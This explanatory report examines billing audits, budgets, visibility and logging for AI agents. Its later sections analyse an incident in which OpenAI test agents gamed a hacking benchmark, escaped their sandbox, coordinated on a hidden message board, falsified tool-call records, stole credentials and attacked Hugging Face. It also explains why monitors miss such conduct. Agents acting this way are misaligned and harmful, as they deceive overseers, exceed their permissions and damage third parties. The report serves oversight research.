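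Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, which removes the incentive to report more tokens. This works for text the user can count, but reasoning models often produce a lot of text that the provider hides. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term *token inflation* for when a provider increases the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. It also warns of *call inflation* in services that run agents for their customers.

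Researchers have proposed several ways to audit token counts:

- *Prediction.* *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the amount of hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The user needs no help from the provider, but an estimate can show only that a count is implausible.
- *Commitment.* In *CoIn* (2025), a trusted auditor checks the count against a hash tree built from numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens. It also checks whether the hidden text is relevant, to catch padding. It detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.
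- *Access to the model.* In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a trusted auditor with access to the provider's model estimates how many tokens it normally uses for a given text. The auditor needed about 70 queries to identify a provider that misreported its counts.

A provider may be able to defeat such audits. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three recent auditing methods and found that, in the most permissive setting, a provider could inflate hidden reasoning by 1,469% on average without detection. By their calculation, this would raise a $100 bill to about $1,569. Even when the user could see all the reasoning, the provider could split the text differently to overstate the token count by 50.85%.

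Hoque and colleagues explain that an auditor who sees only what the provider supplies can check whether the provider's reports are consistent, but not whether they are true. They recommend evidence the provider doesn't control, from sources such as secure hardware, cryptographic proofs of the model's calculation, or a third party that reruns it. These studies show that a dishonest provider could overcharge without being detected, not that any provider does.

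### Agents that know their budgets

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents work better when they can see how much of their tool-call budget they have used and how much remains. Its Budget Tracker gives the agent brief advice on using the budget, then shows the calls used and remaining for each tool after every tool result. The next table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions. The limit applied separately to searches and to opening web pages.

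| Tracker | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Average pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

Without the tracker, the agent used only about 14 of its 100 searches on average. Liu and colleagues report that it often stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, and it had no information about its remaining budget. With the tracker and a limit of 10, it did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at 31.3% lower cost. But it spent more than the agent without the tracker under the same limit of 10. Showing an agent its remaining budget can therefore increase its spending, so a cap is still needed.

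The accuracy gains were small. With a limit of 100, the tracker raised the score from 12.6% to 14.6%, but each figure varied by about 1.2 points between runs. The tracker adds advice as well as numbers, and any extra text might affect the result. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested this in coding agents with a placebo sentence and found that adding a sentence changed the outcomes regardless of its content.

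Ye and Tan measured a much larger saving. They had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems, once with no token limit and up to six rounds of revision, and once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

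The token cap probably contributed little to this saving, because the limited agents used far fewer than 50,000 tokens on average. The lower limit on rounds and the budget messages in the prompt are more likely causes, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

An agent that knows its remaining budget may still plan poorly with it. Lin and colleagues asked five leading models to estimate, as they worked, how much more budget they would need and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Models that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that when models had a limited number of tool calls, where they used them matched only weakly with where calls were most useful.

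### Stopping a run partway

When an agent reaches its limit, the harness can refuse further calls but can't undo earlier ones. Suppose the shop's agent pays Harlow Print and runs out of budget before it marks the invoice as paid. The next run finds the invoice still marked as unpaid and may pay it again. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a similar problem for coding agents that lose access to the model partway through a session. By then they have used tokens and changed files, and a restart loses the context they had built up.

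The harness can make a stop less disruptive by warning the agent early, for example when it has used 80% of its budget, and by reserving enough for closing steps such as updating financial records. It can also save a record after each action and check the state of outside systems before restarting. Stopping between actions is usually safer than interrupting one, but the last action may then push usage over the limit.

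The stop also has to apply to everything the agent started, including subagents and scheduled scripts. Otherwise, they may keep using resources after the main run ends.

The harness, rather than the agent, should report why a run ended, since agents often claim to have finished incomplete work and a stopped agent may have no budget left for a final message. In Ye and Tan's design, the harness records each run as fulfilled, in violation of a limit, out of time or cancelled. A user who sees "in violation of a limit" knows to check for half-finished work.

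### Why a spending cap does not bound harm

A spending cap limits only the spending it counts, and it doesn't prevent damage that costs little. An agent with access to a shop's customer database might delete it with one tool call that costs a fraction of a cent, without exceeding any limit on tokens, money or time.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, separates budgets from permissions. A budget limits how much permitted work an agent can do, but doesn't permit any action. The operator has to decide separately whether the agent may, for example, delete records, and whether a person must approve the deletion first.

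Limiting the number of risky actions can reduce harm that accumulates. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that responds to technical incidents and may make at most 20 changes to live systems. A similar limit on emails would stop an agent from sending the wrong message to a thousand customers, but a limit of 20 database changes doesn't help if the first one deletes everything. To guard against that, the operator needs to withhold permission to delete data or keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

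## Who can see an agent's actions

Permissions and budgets limit what an agent can do, but someone still has to find out what it did within those limits. In the invoice case, six parties might want to know what the agent did, and each normally has access to different evidence.

| Party | Final message | List of tool calls | Arguments and raw results | Model's reasoning | Retained logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
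| User (the shop owner) | Yes | Depends on the product | Sometimes, often behind a click | A summary or nothing | Rarely |
| Operator (the bookkeeping company) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it records them | What the developer supplies, often a summary | Its own |
| Model developer | Yes, as text from its model | The requests the model wrote | As text that passed through the model | Yes | Its own, for as long as its terms allow |
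| Tool provider (the payment company) | No | Only calls to its own service | Only for those calls | No | Its own |
| Affected third party (Harlow Print) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Regulator | On request | On request | On request | On request, if anyone kept it | On request |

The party with the most records doesn't always have the best evidence. The developer can read the model's reasoning but can't tell from it whether the operator's harness ran the payment tool. Harlow Print has no record of the run but knows whether the €420 arrived.

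Some companies fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and also runs the product, so it can combine both sets of records. For HubSpot's Breeze agents, OpenAI provides the models, HubSpot runs the platform, and HubSpot's business customers configure the agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, point out that neither the platform operator nor the customer can fully see what the other contributes.

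### What the user's screen shows

Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten showed users detailed traces of the agent's actions and its reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the business products, it was unclear from public documents whether anyone could monitor a single run. The researchers relied on makers' documents and correspondence and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so a product may show more or less than these counts suggest.

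Small differences in display can matter. Suppose the bookkeeping software collapses the invoice run into the line "Used 3 tools". The owner can't tell whether the third call checked the payment or made a second one. A line for each call, with the payee and amount, would let her tell without showing her the whole trace.

In early 2026, programmers complained after Anthropic changed the default display of its coding agent, Claude Code, to show a line such as "Read 3 files" instead of the files' names. The technology news site The Register reported the reaction in *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* (2026). Programmers said they had used the file names to notice when the agent was working in the wrong part of a project or was about to change something they wanted left alone. One said that interrupting the agent at that point had saved thousands of tokens. A user who relied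 on a screen reader objected that the only alternative, a "verbose" mode, produced far too much text to listen to.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that Anthropic had changed verbose mode to show file paths and had moved fuller details behind a keyboard shortcut. He wanted defaults that suited most users, with settings for the rest. Some critics still wanted a separate setting for file names. The complaints came from people who cared enough to post, so they don't show what most users prefer.

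After the change, Claude Code could still display the information in verbose mode. But most users don't read logs, and reading one the next day is too late to stop the agent. The default display therefore largely determines what users can catch during a run.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt shows the user one action before it happens and waits for permission. In the Index, three agents for developers asked before editing files or running commands, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as signing in or paying. ChatGPT Agent, for example, asked before a checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, continued without approval once the user had started it. HubSpot's agents required approval by default, but those that started automatically could work in the background without approval.

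Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a user who has approved fifty harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely. If the shop's agent asked before every mailbox search, the owner would probably be in the habit of clicking "Allow" by the time it asked to pay someone. If it asked only before payments, she would probably read the prompts more closely, but she would see less of what else it did.

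The wording of the prompt also matters, because the owner can tell what she is approving from "Pay €420 to Harlow Print?" but not from "Allow `pay_invoice`?". The harness should take the payee and amount from the request it is about to execute, because the model's own description of the payment could be wrong. Even an accurate prompt may reveal little, since a user who approves `bash cleanup.sh` approves everything in the script, and a log entry that she clicked "Allow" doesn't show that she read it first.

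A user who notices a problem also needs a way to stop the run. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop control for 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four others that ran autonomously. Some business platforms only let the customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

### Why reasoning is not a record of action

Some products show the model's written reasoning while it works. The model writes this text just as it writes the final message, though it can look like a log. The reasoning can also contradict what the agent reports. One agent noted that it couldn't attach a handbook, then sent an email saying that it had.

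Users often see only a summary of an agent's thinking, which may leave out an important sentence. Claude Code stopped showing even these summaries by default. Anthropic's Boris Cherny said that most people don't look at them and that skipping them made the product faster. He added that the change affected only the display and that users could turn the summaries back on.

Outsiders rarely see the full text of an agent's reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation in June. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

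An agent's written reasoning is still useful for working out why it did something. In July 2025, a coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to make such changes. As Solozobov notes, the deletion was easy to establish afterwards. It was harder to establish who had authorised it, which policy applied and what reasoning led to it. Written reasoning can suggest why the agent deleted the database, but it can't settle who authorised the deletion or which policy applied.

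Models also differ in what researchers call *monitorability*, which is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. An overseer who relies on reading such a model's reasoning would probably miss more misbehaviour. A log of executed calls doesn't become less useful in this way, because the harness writes it, not the model.

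### Identifying agents to other people

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann et al., 2024) sets out three ways to make agents more visible. With *agent identifiers*, people and services can tell that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. *Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can intervene. *Activity logs* keep a record for later investigation.

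Each measure helps different parties. With an identifier, the payment company would know that an agent sent the Harlow order and whom to contact about it. Monitoring could let the operator block a second payment to the same supplier. A log would help an auditor months later. Chan and colleagues also consider people who run agents on their own, with no operator to keep records. The companies that supply computing power or tools might then have to provide some of the visibility, which Chan and colleagues warn could threaten privacy and concentrate power in those companies.

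Identifiers were still uncommon at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven had stable, published technical details that a website could use to recognise them. Six looked like human visitors because they used the identifier of an ordinary Chrome browser and home or local network addresses. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.

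Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. The signature let a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that the user had asked for it.

### What makers disclose

Customers comparing agents will find little published information about their safety. The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, on topics such as guardrails, isolation from other systems and outside testing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing for 66% of entries for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields.

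The makers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found documented outside testing for only three. Companies with empty fields may have done testing that the public can't see. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on four agents. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) also found plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety.

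### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system. Article 21 lets authorities obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request. None of these articles entitles an ordinary user or an affected third party to a copy of the logs.

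These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk, because paying invoices is not one of the listed uses, but an agent that screened job applicants would. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 describes the purposes that the recorded events must serve, such as identifying risks, and doesn't list tool calls, arguments or results, so a log less detailed than the invoice trace might comply. Six months of logs may also not go back far enough to cover an error that nobody notices until the annual accounts.

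In the United States, standards for agents are voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre has consulted on how to identify agents, authorise them and audit their actions. In September, executives of six large AI and chip companies signed a White House document that also relies on voluntary steps. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these include monitoring whether AI systems follow human intentions and working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

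### Objections to fuller visibility

A detailed log can invade the privacy of people who never used the agent. The log of the invoice run contains three suppliers' names and prices, and perhaps their bank details and the text of their emails. None of the suppliers agreed to let the bookkeeping company keep a copy. A large store of such logs also attracts thieves, especially if the harness recorded passwords or access keys that tools returned. Storing and protecting the logs costs money, and they are useful only if someone reads them.

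Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic considers details of its training and computing power commercially sensitive and says that other information could help malicious actors. But evaluators may need the same information to judge a model's risks. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings between AI companies and evaluators described disputes over such information, as well as redactions.

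These are good reasons not to publish complete logs, but much weaker reasons to hide an agent's actions from the person who gave it the task. The shop owner already has access to her mailbox and payments, so a list of what the agent did there would reveal little that she isn't entitled to know.

The operator can show other people part of the log without revealing the rest. If Harlow Print disputes the payment, the operator can show it only the entry for that payment and use a Merkle tree to prove that the entry belongs to the full log. The operator needs to add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a simple entry, such as a payment of €420, and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

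Retention limits reduce the damage from a leak. For example, the operator could delete the emails after a month and keep the tool names, times and hashes for longer. An investigator could then still see that a search took place, but not what it returned. A short limit therefore protects privacy but makes it harder to investigate problems that take a long time to surface.

A third option is to show sensitive records only to auditors. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners.

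### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Until then, independent evaluators had mostly tested models from outside the companies before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that such testing misses risks that depend on how developers use and control their models internally. It recommends that embedded evaluators examine how companies monitor their own agents and what permissions those agents have, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

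The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR says outsiders investigating a serious incident involving an agent would need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. METR also wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar behaviour. Logs alone would provide only the transcripts.

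Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, a choice that drew an objection about conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a business partnership and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

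On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement closer to what it had promised. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

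OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilots, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the run's records and of the model at different stages |
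| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what their evaluation needs. Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships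 with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often gets to approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come largely from the announcements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

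Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo say what it could not see. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

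These arrangements mainly cover the companies' own training and internal use of agents, so they won't help the shop owner find out what happened in her mailbox. Anthropic excludes customer data even from METR's access, and OpenAI's first pilots concentrate on models in training and internal use. Her view of her own run still depends on what the bookkeeping company records and chooses to show her.

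## Whether a record of actions gives oversight

People want access to an agent's records because they expect to use them to control it. The argument is that if software records an agent's tool use, people can find harmful actions and stop them. It depends on five premises:

- The record is complete, so it contains the actions that matter.
- The record is authentic, so its entries describe what really happened.
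- Someone reads it, or runs software that does.
- The reader judges it correctly.
- Someone can act in time to prevent or limit the harm.

Oversight requires all five conditions to hold at once. If each held independently in 90% of cases, all five would hold in only about 59% (0.9⁵). An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested all five.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran them in isolated environments without direct internet access, and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's research network.

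Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Many agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could use Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

At OpenAI's offices, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

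People had noticed signs of trouble well before the attack:

| Date | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
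| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, blocked some of the routes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It removed the attackers and announced the incident publicly |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

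Most of this table comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did and why, but their scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies, so they didn't examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

### Whether the record was complete

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. To check the transcripts for completeness, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched them for the action that had written each message. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because the agents' environments had reset partway through a run. An operator couldn't have made this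 estimate without a second record of the same events.

With a gap that large, the record can't rule out that an agent took a particular action. Agents had also exchanged some files through outside services that the copy of the board didn't cover.

Early data gave the investigators a misleading picture. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, it gave them a much broader set, and they revised their report substantially. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others.

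Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but states that the company didn't know which model was responsible.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. Hugging Face couldn't have reconstructed all of these actions from its own logs. It recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had taken over and used as a base, then matched them with its platform's logs. The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

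Until 20 July, neither company had connected OpenAI's transcripts with the attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts showed agents attacking Hugging Face, but OpenAI hadn't examined them, and Hugging Face had evidence only of an attack by unknown agents. OpenAI then found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials. The companies' later accounts are not fully independent, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's.

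### Whether it was authentic

Wijk and colleagues found false records of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These cases were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for larger or subtler falsification and found none, but couldn't rule it out, because a successful attempt might leave no sign in the transcript. Signing the entries would not have corrected them, since they were already false when they were written.

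OpenAI also found that agents had tried to tamper with their records, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs and did not check its claims.

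The message board had a different weakness, because agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly, but they didn't have the transcripts from the last days before OpenAI made the copy.

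### Whether anyone read it

OpenAI had mainly used its monitors of models' reasoning on internal coding agents. The monitoring system it has since deployed was not running on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents often discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

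People can't read everything at this scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of the transcripts that the investigators received ran to millions of tokens. An obvious alternative is to read a random sample. Suppose an overseer reads 1% of runs and ten runs are bad. Each bad run has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of reading at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

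To raise that chance to 95%, the overseer would have to read about 26% of all runs.

Sampling works much better when misconduct is widespread. With 700 agents in the attack, a 1% sample would almost certainly have included at least one. A few hours after the first message, when about 50 agents had found the board, the chance was about 40%. To act before the attack, the overseer would still have had to read the right part of a very long transcript within three days.

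The other option is to have software check every action, but rare misconduct makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of them bad, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

false alarms. Even if it catches all ten bad actions, only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. At five minutes per alarm, someone would need more than 800 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 100,000.

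A second monitor can check the alarms from the first. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 100 false alarms remain. If each monitor catches 90% of bad actions, both will flag about eight of the ten bad actions. In practice, two language models may make the same mistakes, so more false alarms would probably remain.

Safety filters can also stop language models from reading the most important records. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. Wijk and colleagues met similar filters at OpenAI, which then gave them access to a model without the filters. An operator that plans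 to use a model for investigations should therefore test it beforehand on logs that contain real attack commands.

### What careful reading can reveal

Reading logs can reveal a lot that final results don't. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks. They used language models to search the logs of 13 models for unfair failures, then checked each task themselves. Half of the tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

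When the researchers then scored the models only on the other 25 tasks, the average rate at which a model succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of the increase may come from how they chose the tasks, since they began with those that almost every model failed. But the faults are real, and they could not be seen in the original scores.

The logs also showed differences between models that an airline could not have seen from their similar scores. On tasks where a simulated customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

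Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what to look for before searching, because this determines which errors matter most. Someone searching for deleted databases should design the search to miss as few as possible, since a person can easily dismiss the false alarms. This advice works well for events that are rare and easy to recognise, but less well for something vague, such as "suspicious behaviour", where someone might have to read a long transcript for each of 10,000 alarms.

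The researchers also recommend having people check a sample of a model's labels and giving the reader the agent's full instructions. Without the instructions, a reader can't tell whether an agent broke a rule. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes the same point in an example that uses logs to check whether a hacking test worked as intended.

Critics could object that if language models read the logs, someone still has to check the models. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. That is probably true for a clearly defined behaviour, but the investigation at OpenAI shows that reconstructing a complicated series of events is much harder.

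### Whether readers judged it correctly

On 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they saw no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain this decision in detail. Activity that looks like an attack may have seemed normal to the staff in a test of hacking ability. More complete logs would not have helped much, because the staff had already found the important facts and underestimated how serious they were.

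Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The model's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could check only in part. One agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of these errors went unnoticed for a while.

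The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful code change with an innocent-looking description. The model's account didn't make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no case of this. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, but not the risk of ordinary mistakes.

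Readers of these records also reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Their explanation is probably better than Hugging Face's, because they had the agents' reasoning and messages while Hugging Face had mostly commands. But OpenAI had the reasoning too, and still described the attack as Hugging Face did. The motive affects the remedy, since hiding the solutions more carefully would not stop agents that are trying to study the scorer.

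### Verdicts on shortened records

Overseers may be tempted to work from shortened versions of long transcripts. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how this affects a language model's verdicts. They had models judge the same agent runs in the original version, in a version with some details hidden, and in one with those details restored. The correct verdict for each run was the same in all three versions. The next table gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong, or that the model could no longer give, once the details were hidden.

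| What the judge could no longer see | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The separate steps inside a combined action | 31.0% |
| What a subagent did, apart from the result it returned | 30.9% |
| The earlier part of the run | 20.3% |

The figures combine seven models, four sets of test cases and four methods of judging. Restoring the details recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and lost 5.2% of those that had survived. Missing evidence was therefore the main cause of the losses, although ordinary inconsistency between judgements probably contributed. The researchers replaced the earlier part of a run with a simple marker, so a well-written summary might do less damage than these results suggest.

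When models gave a verdict directly, most of their failures were wrong verdicts. When the instructions required them to identify their evidence first, they more often gave no verdict. Giving no verdict is better than giving a wrong one if someone then checks the full record, but it doesn't help if the operator's software assumes that a missing verdict means nothing is wrong.

In the invoice case, a harness might shorten the records of the payment and the later status check to one line, "invoice paid and confirmed". A judge that saw only this line couldn't tell whether the agent had ever called `get_payment`. It might also accept the line as true, because confident closing messages easily mislead such judges.

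A safer way to save reading time is to direct the reader to the relevant part of the full record. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a tool that runs alongside an agent and builds a graph linking the agent's conclusions to the actions, files and checks behind them. The shop owner could follow the links from the claim "checked that the payment went through" to the `get_payment` call and its result. *LEDGER* describes the graph as an aid to review, not a replacement for the evidence.

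Starting from an agent's claims is useful for checking what it reports, but the reviewer may never reach an action that the agent left out. If an agent wrote to a secret message board and didn't mention it, no claim would lead the reviewer there. To find it, the reviewer would need to search separately through everything the agent did.

### Whether anyone could act in time

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to stop the tests. Once the attack began, there was much less time. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. This happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

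OpenAI's response on 19 July shows how much agents can do before responders act on an alert. The security tool issued the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool.

Stopping all the work took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. An overseer who sees a problem also needs to know what else is running and how to turn it off.

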